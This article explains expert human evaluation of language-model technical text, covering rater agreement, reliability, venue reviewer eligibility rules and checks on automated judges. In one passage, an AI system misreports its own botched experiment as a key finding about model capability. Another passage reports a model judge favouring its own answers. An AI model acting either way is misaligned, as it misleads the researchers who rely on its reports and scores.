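# Qualified Raters and Inter-Annotator Agreement in Human Evaluation of Expert Technical Text

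## What expert raters do and what their agreement measures

In expert human evaluation, people who know a specialist subject read a sample of a language model's texts on it and score their quality against written criteria. Researchers use the method to evaluate paper reviews, research summaries, answers to scientific questions and explanations of techniques. One person's scores may reflect their habits or fatigue, so a study usually has several people score the same texts and reports how closely their scores match.

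Human evaluation of generated text is older than today's models. In *Evaluation of Text Generation*, a survey of the field, Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) called it the gold standard for almost every text-generation task because most such tasks are open-ended, and two competent people will summarise the same document differently. They also called it expensive and inconsistent from one study to the next. Measuring agreement among raters only partly addresses that inconsistency, because of how the agreement figure is produced.

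### From a sample of texts to a score

Take an invented case. A university wants to know whether a language model can explain research methods to new doctoral students. The researchers draw sixty methods at random from recent papers and have the model explain each one. Had they picked sixty favourites instead, the scores would describe the model's performance on those favourites and little else. Each explanation is an *item*, the unit that receives a rating. (An item can also be part of a text, such as a single claim.)

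They recruit three raters, all of whom have published work that uses such methods. Three is the most common number in the computational linguistics papers that Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. Some studies go further and admit only people whom a particular conference or journal would accept as reviewers.

Each rater receives a *rubric*, which contains the written categories, levels and instructions for the task. A *category* is one quality that raters score separately. The four categories in this rubric are correctness, completeness, clarity and significance. Significance is whether the explanation picks out the points that matter most to someone about to use the method. Each category has five *levels*, numbered 1 to 5. The rubric also contains *anchors*, which are descriptions or examples that fix the meaning of a level. For example, the anchor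 for a 2 on correctness might be "a student who followed this would get a wrong result".

The raters then work alone. If they conferred first, matching scores might show only that one of them was persuasive.

One of the sixty items explains cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a predictive formula will do on new data. It correctly describes the basic procedure, in which a researcher splits the data into ten parts, fits the formula on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. It then advises a researcher with thousands of candidate variables to first keep the twenty that track the outcome best in the whole data set, and to cross-validate a formula built on those twenty. This advice is badly wrong, because choosing the twenty already used the outcomes in every part, including the part meant for testing. With enough candidate variables,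 the procedure will show impressive accuracy even on random numbers.

The three raters score the item as follows.

| Category | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Significance | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Three raters make three pairs. For correctness, completeness and clarity, one of the three pairs matches exactly in each category, and for significance none does. Repeating the count over all sixty items gives a raw percentage of agreement for each category. Raw percentages are inflated when raters use only part of the scale, since people who give nearly everything a 4 will often match regardless of what they read. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures, warns that raw agreement alone can overestimate reliability. Most studies therefore also report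 a *chance-corrected coefficient*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Last, the researchers combine the scores, most simply by averaging them. The average of all twelve numbers in the table is 3.6, which is a fairly good score even though the explanation would lead a student to a false result. This is a good reason to report the categories separately.

Real evaluations work in much the same way. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of twelve specialists in high-temperature superconductivity, who wrote 67 questions about their field. Six AI systems answered the questions. Nine of the specialists then scored subsets of the answers without knowing which system had produced which. They rated balance of perspective, factual completeness, succinctness and supporting evidence on a three-level scale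 (good, ok, bad), where the invented study has five levels. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers kept a score only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and category, and then averaged the remaining scores. The systems date from late 2024, so the scores are now out of date.

### Why the raters must know the field

The bad tip is as fluent as the sentences around it, so its style doesn't reveal the error. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, draw on psychological research showing that people more readily judge a statement true when it is easy to read. They treat this as a case of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the judgement of particular qualities. A lay reader of the cross-validation item has little besides that impression to judge it by.

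Celikyilmaz and colleagues explain that raters can judge the fluency of a machine translation without seeing the original, but they must read both languages to judge whether it preserves the meaning. Similarly, raters of expert technical text need to know the state of the research field to judge whether the text represents it correctly. Guo and colleagues found that systems cited early evidence for one account of how electrons pair in a family of superconductors but omitted later work that had revised it. A reader could confirm that every reference in such an answer exists and still be misinformed.

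Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low for the models under test, and 22% of runs returned no answer. Its write-up presented these failures as a key finding about what those models can do, and a reader who had never run such an experiment would take this for an interesting result.

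Automatic measures of text quality are hard to use for catching these errors. They traditionally count the overlap between a model's output and a reference text written by a human, and long technical text usually has no such reference, as Mei and colleagues note. Where something similar exists, experts had to write it. For a question about one theory of superconductivity, the panel of Guo and colleagues listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should include, and even the best answers covered only a few. Drawing up that list takes a specialist, and it often takes a specialist to recognise that an answer has made one of its points in other words.

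Good prose can still sway expert raters. Rater C is as qualified as the others and still gave the item a 4 for correctness. Elangovan and colleagues recommend having raters check claims one at a time, so that an overall impression has less influence on their judgments. In 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, raters instead judged factual correctness and completeness on an impression scale. However, raters cannot judge the coherence of an explanation from its separate claims.

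### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Agreement* is how closely different raters' scores for the same items match. Raters A and B both gave the cross-validation item a 2 for correctness, so they agree on that score.

*Reliability* is the extent to which scores reflect stable differences between items rather than chance or the choice of rater. Suppose rater A scores three explanations 2, 3 and 4 for clarity, while rater B scores them 3, 4 and 5. The raters never agree exactly, but their scores have the same order and the same gaps, so either set would be enough to identify the clearest explanation. If every rater instead gives every explanation a 4, agreement is perfect, but the scores can't be used to distinguish the explanations. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) makes the same distinction: agreement is about whether responses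 coincide, and reliability is about whether raters consistently distinguish different responses.

Even a single rater's scores vary by chance. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than those at its ends. The 65% figure may overstate the problem for trained experts, because users of recommendation systems do not work from a rubric with anchors. Still, one rater's score of 3 is weak evidence that an item is a 3 and not a 2 or a 4.

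*Validity* is whether the scores measure the intended quality. Suppose A, B and C all learned cross-validation from the same lecture notes, which contained the bad tip. All three give the item a 5 for correctness. They agree and would give the same score next week, but they are wrong. An agreement coefficient can't reveal the error because it is calculated only from the scores. Finding it would take a rater who had learned the method elsewhere, or someone who tried the procedure on random numbers.

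In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training marked evaluative language in texts from several subject areas. They agreed with each other most on texts about entertainment, but their agreement with a senior researcher on those texts was among the lowest. The senior researcher's labels are also one person's reading, so the mismatch does not prove the trainees wrong. However, anyone who had seen only the trainees' agreement with each other would have judged their entertainment labels the most reliable.

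Reliability is still necessary for validity. If an explanation's score depends mainly on who rated it, the score cannot measure the explanation's quality.

### Checkable matters and matters of judgement

How much researchers should worry about a disagreement between raters depends on the question. Some questions have an answer that a rater can look up or work out, such as whether a cited paper exists and contains the result attributed to it. If raters disagree on such a question, someone has made a mistake, and a majority vote is a poor way to find out who, because two raters who did not open the paper could outvote one who did. Careful raters should almost always agree on these questions, and when they do not, researchers should suspect the rubric or the raters' work.

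With significance, however, two raters can disagree without either having misread the text. Rater A might give the cross-validation item a 5 because it discusses at length how many parts to split the data into, the decision that causes the most trouble in A's own research. Rater C, who works with measurements over time, might give it a 2 because shuffling such data into parts destroys their order and the explanation never mentions this. Their disagreement is information about how differently two competent users see the text, and a third opinion would not show that one of them had erred.

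In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, compared with 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The gap is modest, which is unsurprising because choosing between two legal reports also involves plenty of judgement.

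Some disagreement on matters of judgement is error. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Some disagreements reflected real differences over how well a technique would work, while others arose because one person had misread the proposal. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% for the revised preferences in which researchers reported strong confidence. Agreement was measured against a separate pair of researchers, so the rise does not merely reflect compromise within a pair. Keeping only proposals at least two points apart brought the estimate for the final set to 77%, though this raises agreement by excluding close calls.

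A single score can also mix the two kinds of question. Rater C may have given a 4 for correctness because C overlooked the bad tip, or because C saw it and thought it a tolerable simplification for beginners. Only a comment from C, or a rubric with separate items for errors and their seriousness, would show which.

### Human ratings as the check on automated judges

Language models now do much of this scoring. A researcher gives the model the rubric and the text, and it returns the scores, an arrangement known as *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for large language model). It is fast and cheap, and half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read in full use it. Someone still has to check that the automated scores are good. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which researchers collect expert ratings on a convenient sample, compare them with the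 model's, and let the model rate everything else if agreement passes some threshold.

Comparing models' ratings with those of experts regularly reveals faults in the models' ratings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), several models repeated clinical specialists' comparison of medical answers. They generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but differed significantly on the other ranks. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its average rank correlation with the specialists was −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. In *AnalyticsGPT* (2026), a panel of models scored answers to questions about research publications far more leniently than two subject experts did. For the paper's own system, chance-corrected agreement between the panel and each expert was zero on two of the four categories.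 The experts' agreement with each other was also low, at 0.141 to 0.342.

Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any automated judge can match them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared an automated judge with experts who ranked computer-generated research reports. The judge matched the experts' preferences 51.6% of the time. This was close to the 55% at which the experts matched each other, under a strict rule that counted a tie against a non-tie as a disagreement. The gap was larger on the safety proposals of Baig and colleagues, where the best model reached 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

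The procedure does not catch errors that the experts share. If all three raters approve the bad cross-validation tip, an automated judge that also approves it will look more accurate, and it may then score thousands of explanations that no expert reads. Evaluators usually set the human ratings aside once the judge has passed, which makes such a mistake harder to find later. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes keeping them. The model rates every item, experts rate a carefully chosen subset, and the analysis treats the expert rating as the quantity of interest, which is missing for the remaining items.

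## Restricting raters to people eligible to review for a venue

A study that relies on expert raters has to decide who counts as an expert. One option is to admit only people who are eligible to review for a scientific venue. Many conferences publish an *eligibility rule*, the conditions a person must meet to serve as a reviewer. Such a rule is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but venues write these rules to staff peer review, which is a different job from scoring a language model's output.

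### What the venues require

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required its 2026 reviewers to have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student in machine learning or a related field, and to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers in related venues. ICML gave examples of related venues but not a complete list. It also let reviewers decide what "primary author" means, since customs differ between subfields.

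ACL Rolling Review runs peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scientific society for computational research on language. According to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), reviewers as of May 2025 needed two papers in main ACL events or in Findings, a companion series for papers not accepted to a conference's main programme. They also needed a third paper, either in the society's online archive or at a major machine-learning or AI venue.

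The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a lower bar for reviewers in 2027. An author qualifies with one accepted paper at any of 25 listed venues, which cover machine learning, language, computer vision, general AI and robotics. At least one author of each submission must normally register as a reviewer.

These rules admit different people. A roboticist with one paper at a robotics conference meets ICLR's condition but may never have worked with a language model. A computational linguist with three papers at LREC, a conference on language resources, met the May 2025 ACL rule but doesn't meet ICLR's, because LREC is not on ICLR's list. A doctoral student with two first-author papers on computer vision could review for ICML but not for ACL. A study that describes its raters only as "qualified to review for top AI conferences" could have recruited any of the three.

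Venues also use the thresholds to share out reviewing work. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, presents reviewing as something authors owe in return for having their own papers reviewed, and the chairs require authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper. ACL Rolling Review changed its system in 2025 partly because some big labs submitted many papers and put forward the same senior author for all of them. A venue in this position has to set its threshold low enough to fill its reviewer pool. Requiring two papers rather than one or four is therefore a compromise between reviewers' competence and the number of reviewers needed, and it doesn't measure how much experience a good judge needs.

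### The reasons behind the rules

ICML gives a separate reason for each of its conditions. It asks for research experience so that reviewers can evaluate a submission's methods, interpret its results and judge its contribution against earlier work. The same reason applies well to rating technical text for correctness and completeness, because someone who has designed experiments and had to defend them is more likely to notice the bad tip in the cross-validation item than someone who has only read about the method. The ICLR chairs similarly say that newcomers may lack the expertise to spot common mistakes in experimental design or to judge whether a finding is new.

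Reviewing experience carries over less well to errors that are rare in papers by human authors. Reviewers ordinarily assume that the authors ran the experiments they describe and that the cited papers exist. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) dropped these assumptions in *FARS*, where they asked researchers to review papers written by their automated research system. The reviewers could open each paper's code, logs and raw output, and they had to check the manuscript for eight kinds of failure, including invented citations and unverifiable results. They flagged integrity problems in 47 of 282 reviews. Ordinary reviewing gives people little practice at these checks, so researchers who want them in a study have to ask for them and supply the materials.

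ICML requires prior authorship on the grounds that authors understand the peer review process, at least from their own side, and know the conventions for writing reviews and corresponding with authors. This knowledge is directly useful for rating paper reviews written by a model, because a person who has revised a paper in response to reviews has some idea which comments help and which only sound severe. Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to rating explanations of research methods, since there is no author to correspond with and no decision to accept or reject.

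Reviewing habits can even interfere with rating. ICLR's chairs describe a significant finding as one that is new, unexpected and important. In the invented study's rubric, "significant" means choosing the right points for a method's users. A good explanation of cross-validation meets that definition but contains nothing new, so a rater who applied the conference meaning might give it a 1. Tang and colleagues anticipated similar habits and instructed reviewers not to mark papers down for being short, and to treat a well-motivated hypothesis refuted by rigorous experiments as a full contribution.

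One reason ACL Rolling Review gives for restricting who can review has less to do with individual skill than with differences between scientific communities. Reviewers from too diverse a pool may judge a submission by the norms and expectations of another community, which frustrates authors.

How far this applies to model outputs depends on the category. A rater's community should make little difference to the correctness score, because the bad cross-validation tip is wrong in any field. ICLR's chairs call correctness mostly objective but significance entirely subjective, and they think a shared taste in problems and solutions defines a research community. Raters from one community will therefore probably agree more about significance than raters from several, but that is an improvement only if the same community will read the text. ACL reviewers are suitable judges of a model that drafts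 related-work sections for ACL papers. The university's explanations, however, are for doctoral students in every department. Three ACL reviewers could agree closely about which points matter to people who analyse text, even if a biologist would find the emphasis useless.

ACL Rolling Review suggests that authors from other fields judge whether their work is connected to a community by whether a substantial proportion of its references come from there. Researchers who are unsure which venue fits their items can use the same rule of thumb. If the sixty methods in the invented study came from papers that mostly cite medical journals, an ACL or ICML credential would be an odd requirement.

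### A credential that others can check

Requiring a publication record has a practical advantage over most descriptions of expertise because the records are public. If a study reports that every rater was a primary author of two peer-reviewed machine-learning papers, readers know roughly what kind of person gave the scores and another team can recruit similar people, whereas the term "domain experts" leaves readers to guess. Researchers can also apply the rule before seeing any ratings, so they are less able to drop raters whose scores they dislike.

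Venues have built tools for this kind of check. ICLR determines eligibility from authors' profiles on OpenReview, the website it uses for reviewing, and may reject a paper without review if a profile contains incorrect information. ACL Rolling Review was developing a qualifications checker in August 2026. Researchers running an ordinary study can't impose a penalty like ICLR's, but they can look up a candidate's papers in a few minutes.

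The records still contain errors. ACL Rolling Review has instructions for authors whose profiles mix their own papers with other people's, and corrections take time because staff review them. A researcher who counts papers under a common name could admit the wrong person. Authorship can also mislead. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that their 2027 policy gives qualified reviewers an incentive to trade in "gift authorships" on work they did not contribute to, and they are watching for such arrangements. ICML's condition of primary authorship offers some protection, but candidates interpret the term themselves. If a study keeps its raters anonymous, readers cannot repeat the check, but the study can still report how many raters met each condition and who verified it.

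An eligibility rule is also useful when a study aims to predict the judgement of a venue's reviewers. If a company wants to know whether ICML reviewers would find its model's paper reviews helpful, the population of interest is people eligible to review for ICML, and a random sample of them would support an estimate for the whole group. However, panels of raters are rarely random samples. Volunteers may have more free time, more interest in AI or less seniority than the typical reviewer. Tang and colleagues used ICLR's rating scale, on which 6 marks the threshold for acceptance, and 17.7% of their reviews gave a 6. They warn readers not to treat the exercise as independent conference review, because they recruited the reviewers as volunteers. They also adapted the scoring instructions to short papers, so a 6 in their study does not mean quite the same thing as a 6 at ICLR.

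### How studies have recruited

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, tested whether AI agents could rewrite missing functions in the code behind published papers on language processing. People then judged whether each attempt was completely correct, had sound logic but a faulty implementation, or had faulty logic. The paper states that all of these raters satisfied the reviewer expectations of leading language-processing and machine-learning venues. In practice, each rater had to meet at least two of three conditions:

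- a doctorate, or several peer-reviewed publications in a relevant discipline;
- at least two first-author papers at leading conferences or journals within the past five years;
- experience of reviewing for one of those venues, or comparable standing as shown by citations and scholarly record.

This rule does not match that of any one venue. A person with a doctorate and an impressive citation record could pass without a first-author paper, and so might not meet ICML's rule. The five-year limit is stricter than anything in ICML's conditions. It makes sense in a fast-moving field, where a paper from 2012 is weak evidence that its author can follow current methods. But raters need to meet only two of the conditions, so the limit is not mandatory.

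The raters were also somewhat lenient. Yan and colleagues report that raters often judged the logic of unfamiliar but plausible solutions to be sound, even when the output was incorrect. Sound logic can produce a wrong output because of a bug, and the middle label allowed for that. But researchers recruit experts in the hope that they won't give credit to a solution just because it looks plausible.

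Tang and colleagues selected raters by judgement, with no fixed publication threshold. They posted an open call on social media, and 583 people applied, 503 of whom reported having reviewed before. The researchers chose 88, mainly on how well their research areas matched the topics of the papers, their academic standing, and their reviewing experience. All 88 had reviewed papers, 72 of them more than twenty, and most were doctoral students. This approach let the researchers consider subject knowledge, which a publication count does not measure, but another team could not reproduce the panel from published criteria as vague as "academic standing".

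Sometimes a more specific qualification is available. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the earlier works that had shaped the central idea of a published paper. Expert annotators reviewed and corrected the results for a benchmark of 924 papers accepted at ICLR 2026. The researchers also asked the papers' own authors whether the lists were right. They received replies about 20 papers, and in 16 cases the authors were satisfied. In all, the authors named nine missing works and called 3 of the 134 listed works unimportant. The person who had an idea is probably the best-informed judge of where it came from, although they may misremember or prefer a flattering history. Anyone else eligible to review for ICLR would have had to guess. This approach only works when each item concerns a particular piece of someone's research, and most of the university's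 sixty explanations do not.

### Knowledge of the item's own subject

Meeting a venue's conditions shows that a person has done research somewhere in a broad field, but not that they know the subject of the item they are rating. Someone with two ICML papers on the theory of optimisation may never have used cross-validation on data with thousands of variables. The papers that Tang and colleagues put out for review covered 67 topics within AI alone, and no single reviewer could know all of them well.

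Venues first decide who may review and then match reviewers to papers, so they don't rely on eligibility to establish that a reviewer suits a particular paper. ICML calculates an affinity score that estimates how well each reviewer fits each paper, and reviewers also bid for the papers they want. Even so, its advice page answers a complaint from reviewers whose lists contained papers far outside their field, probably because authors had added these reviewers after ICML computed the scores. ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants* warns that the three reviewers its software selects for a paper may not fit it well. It asks area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's reviewing, to check and adjust the assignments.

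Sixty items are few enough to match to raters by hand. The university could send candidates the list of sixty methods and ask which ones they have used in their own work, then assign each explanation to three people who have used the method it describes. This would require more than three raters in total, and the researchers would have to allow for different people scoring different items, but each correctness score would come from someone with reason to know whether the explanation is correct. Matching was much easier for Guo and colleagues, whose questions and raters all came from superconductivity research.

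Raters can also choose which papers they review. Tang and colleagues had reviewers claim papers that suited their research areas and interests, with at most three reviewers per paper. Raters' judgments of their own competence are more accurate than affinity scores, and people tend to work harder on things that interest them. But this approach left 26 of the 166 papers with no review and 45 with only one.

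Letting reviewers choose papers may also have affected the scores. No reviewer gave any paper more than a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, and 14 of those had a single reviewer, partly because a paper with three reviewers needed a 6 from all of them. But by Tang and colleagues' figures, 14 of the 45 papers with a single reviewer (31%) received a 6, compared with about 15% of the reviews of all other papers. Some reviewers may have picked papers on topics they already liked, though with only 45 papers, luck may also have played a part. Researchers can avoid this possible bias by asking raters which items they are competent to judge and then assigning them items at random from those.

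Asking raters how sure they are of each score, as ICLR asks its reviewers, is an easier way to handle gaps in their knowledge. In the study by Tang and colleagues, confidence on a five-point scale averaged 3.78, and more than half of the reviews gave a 4. Answers this similar do little to separate raters who know the subject from those who do not. Confidence also fell as ratings rose, from an average of 4.30 among reviews that gave a paper 0 to 3.46 among those that gave it a 6. Weighting reviews by confidence is therefore not a neutral adjustment. It would lower the average rating, though that might be right if flaws are easier to be sure of than merits.

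Confidence scores also can't reveal errors that raters don't know they are making. If rater C had never learned why the cross-validation tip was wrong, C would probably have reported high confidence in that 4 for correctness. A low confidence score is more informative, because few experts admit without a reason that they lack the knowledge to judge something. When a rater reports low confidence, the university could send the item to someone else.

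### Care and independence

People who meet a venue's eligibility rule can still review carelessly. In 2025, ACL Rolling Review introduced penalties for "highly irresponsible" reviewers, including those who write extremely terse reviews or miss deadlines without warning. It took the idea from CVPR, a computer-vision conference that had required all qualified authors to review. CVPR's chairs rejected 19 papers in 2025 that they would otherwise have accepted, as a penalty for irresponsible reviews.

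A study that adopts a venue's eligibility rule still lacks the venue's penalties and the area chairs who press reviewers to improve weak reviews, so it needs its own checks. Tang and colleagues audited the 284 reviews they received and found three that did not match their papers. One discussed a different paper from the same system, one duplicated a review of another paper, and one concerned a paper that the system had not written. The reviewers were experienced volunteers who knew that the results would be published. They also disclosed using a language model to prepare 210 of the 282 valid reviews, mostly, they said, to polish the language or to summarise. A score given after reading a model's summary of an item may partly reflect the summary.

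Being eligible to review does not make a rater independent, and the people with the most interest in a study's outcome are often well qualified to review. Two of the named reviewers in the study by Tang and colleagues are also listed as its authors, and both work at the company that built the system. They were 2 of 88 selected reviewers, so any effect on the averages is probably small, but the eligibility criteria would not have excluded them.

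*LMR-BENCH* is less clear about who its raters were. An appendix describes a panel of thirty specialists from various institutions, but the ethics statement says co-authors did all the human annotation and evaluation, and the paper lists only fourteen authors. Either way, at least some of the raters had a stake in the benchmark. Co-authors know the task well and can be recruited for free, but their ratings may be biased towards results that would help the paper.

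Peer review has separate procedures for such conflicts. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* tell area chairs to check first for conflicts of interest with a paper and to request reassignment if they have one. Researchers can do the same by excluding anyone who helped build the model or write the study and asking the remaining candidates about employment and shared projects.

### Rules that change with demand

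Venues loosen their eligibility criteria when they run short of reviewers. ICML warned in early 2026 that its chairs might broaden the original criteria and require people who did not meet them to review. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose from 10,518 in January to 17,087 (62%), while the reviewer pool grew from 8,633 to 10,636 (23%). The organisers lowered the qualification threshold in the middle of the cycle and gave more work to authors with several submissions. They acknowledged that the quality of reviewing might suffer.

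ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) records that it broadened its reviewer criteria again in August 2026 and lengthened its list of accepted venues. Before May 2025, reviewers had needed three papers in main ACL events or Findings. ACL Rolling Review has now loosened its conditions three times in sixteen months, and none of these changes was based on evidence about who judges papers well. Who counts as "eligible to review for ACL" therefore depends on the date.

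A study should therefore copy the venue's eligibility conditions into its own methods section, with the date, instead of just naming the venue. If it recruits for several months, it should keep to the version it began with. Otherwise, a difference between early and late ratings might come from a change in the raters rather than in the model.

### What the restriction costs

Experts have little time to rate, and an eligibility rule reduces the number who can. Yan and colleagues say the main limitation of their benchmark is the cost of PhD-level annotators, which makes it difficult to enlarge. Preparing one paper for the benchmark took about five hours, whereas judging one piece of generated code took about ten minutes. Collecting three ratings for each of the university's sixty explanations would take thirty hours of qualified people's time at ten minutes per rating, or nine hundred hours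 at five hours per rating.

Many recruits also fail to submit reviews. Of the 88 reviewers whom Tang and colleagues selected, 55 submitted at least one. The researchers obtained 282 reviews, but three for each of the 166 papers would have required 498. Stricter eligibility rules make it harder to replace people who drop out, so researchers may settle for a single rater per item, which leaves them unable to measure agreement. For the university, three careful raters with one paper each may be worth more than one rater with ten. Whether formal expertise changes the scores enough to justify requiring it is an empirical question, and the answer differs between categories.

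The rule also excludes capable people. An engineer who has spent a decade finding data leaks in commercial forecasting systems would catch the error in the cross-validation item at once, but may never have published. A statistician who publishes only in statistics journals might know more about the method than most ICLR reviewers, yet fail ICLR's condition. ICLR's chairs concede that their policy may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published outside the listed venues. They also report that at ICLR 2026, fully reviewed papers with no author on the programme committee were accepted at about half the rate of papers with one. This difference suggests a link between a record in the field and research skill, but the chairs add that many papers in the first group were excellent. Acceptance rates are also evidence of how well people write papers, and a person can be better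 or worse at judging work than at producing it.

Venues have begun to provide for such people. ACL Rolling Review now allows those with an outstanding record of reviewing but too few papers to apply for manual verification. It has also proposed a similar route for people with equivalent experience, and a certification path for secondary reviewers, who assist the official ones. A study can do the same by setting an alternative eligibility condition before recruitment begins. The university might admit anyone who has two primary-author papers, or who has applied the method professionally for three years and can describe a project that used it. The alternative is harder for outsiders to verify than a publication list, so the university should record which route each rater took so that it can compare the two groups' scores on the same items.

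## How raters' expertise changes the ratings

Suppose the university was short of qualified people and also had undergraduates who had never used the methods score the sixty explanations. Their scores might be higher than the experts'. That would matter if the university planned to publish only explanations averaging 4 or more, but not if it only wanted the better of two models and both gained the same half point. The undergraduates might instead rank the two models in the opposite order, which would change the university's choice. Or they might agree with each other less, so that it would take more of them to produce a stable average. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

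Two older studies made researchers wary of non-expert raters. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators assess leading translation systems, and their ranking differed substantially from that of crowd workers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. The professionals also marked individual errors instead of giving overall scores, so expertise was not the only difference. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer found that English teachers could tell human-written stories from model-written ones, but crowd workers mostly could not unless they saw the two side by side.

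### Experts and crowd workers on the same conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of emotional support, which is not a technical subject, by three communication experts, a larger number of crowd workers and three language models. They scored 200 written conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own rubric. Across the four rubrics, all three groups answered the same 21 questions, such as how far the helper gave unsolicited advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

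These questions have no answer key, and the experts often disagreed, so Kumar and colleagues used the experts' agreement with each other as the standard for judging the other raters. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between the experts and the crowd, and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table of results supports 0.33.) Gemini was compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score, so its higher kappa does not show that it outdid the experts. The crowd was also compared with this median, but its agreement was still lower than the experts' agreement with each other.

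Comparing the crowd's agreement figures with the experts' makes it easier to see when a low figure reflects poor rating by the crowd. On whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings, the median for pairs of experts was only 0.29, so the crowd's 0.37 is not evidence of poor rating. On whether a reply explored the person's experiences, the crowd fell well short of the experts, at 0.51 compared with 0.76.

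The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave helpers credit for good intentions. In one conversation, the helper said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts found this dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something that happens to everyone. One crowd worker agreed, but others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding.

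The experts were not necessarily right in all such cases. For six questions, the people who received the support also rated it, and the crowd's scores matched theirs better (a median of 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both inflated their ratings out of politeness. Still, recipients are arguably the authority on whether they felt understood. Similarly, a new doctoral student may be a better judge than a professor of whether an explanation of cross-validation is clear to new doctoral students.

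Training may also explain part of the gap. The crowd workers had received up to an hour of training with feedback for one of the four rubrics. Their median agreement with the experts on that rubric's three questions was 0.51, compared with 0.19 to 0.35 for the other rubrics. But that rubric also had the fewest levels, so training may not be the reason. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and one had trained with another, which could have raised their agreement. Most importantly, none of the 21 questions required checking a technical claim, so the study is poor evidence about who would catch the bad cross-validation tip.

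### Scatter and shared blind spots

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) also studied emotional support, but measured how well lay raters agreed with each other. Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies by GPT-5.6 to people in distress. Lay raters recruited online scored the same replies and 30 more, with about three raters per reply. The categories were soothing (offering comfort), reframing (suggesting another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the person's own account of events or of who was to blame).

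| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and trained average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The figures are weighted kappas, except those for individual lay raters, which use a closely related measure. Individual lay raters agreed poorly with one another, but the average of about three lay scores matched the trained raters' average moderately well. Much of the lay raters' disagreement was therefore random variation, which averaging reduces.

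Averaging does not help when most lay raters overlook the same thing. Chi and colleagues took 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had identified, and a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 of them. With so few instances, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. The lay raters also used a simplified rubric and had little practice, since each saw replies to only one post.

Expertise does not remove all disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models sorted texts into two classes. Some texts were hard for everyone to classify. Where the models disagreed with each other, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%, and agreement among attentive non-experts fell by a similar amount.

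### Medicine, diet and mental health

Comparisons on technical material are fewer and less clear-cut. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected answers from three AI systems to 30 medical questions that people had posted on a public forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which system had written them. The physicians clearly distinguished between the systems, rating ChatGPT-5 highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The lay raters scored all three systems favourably, with little difference between them.

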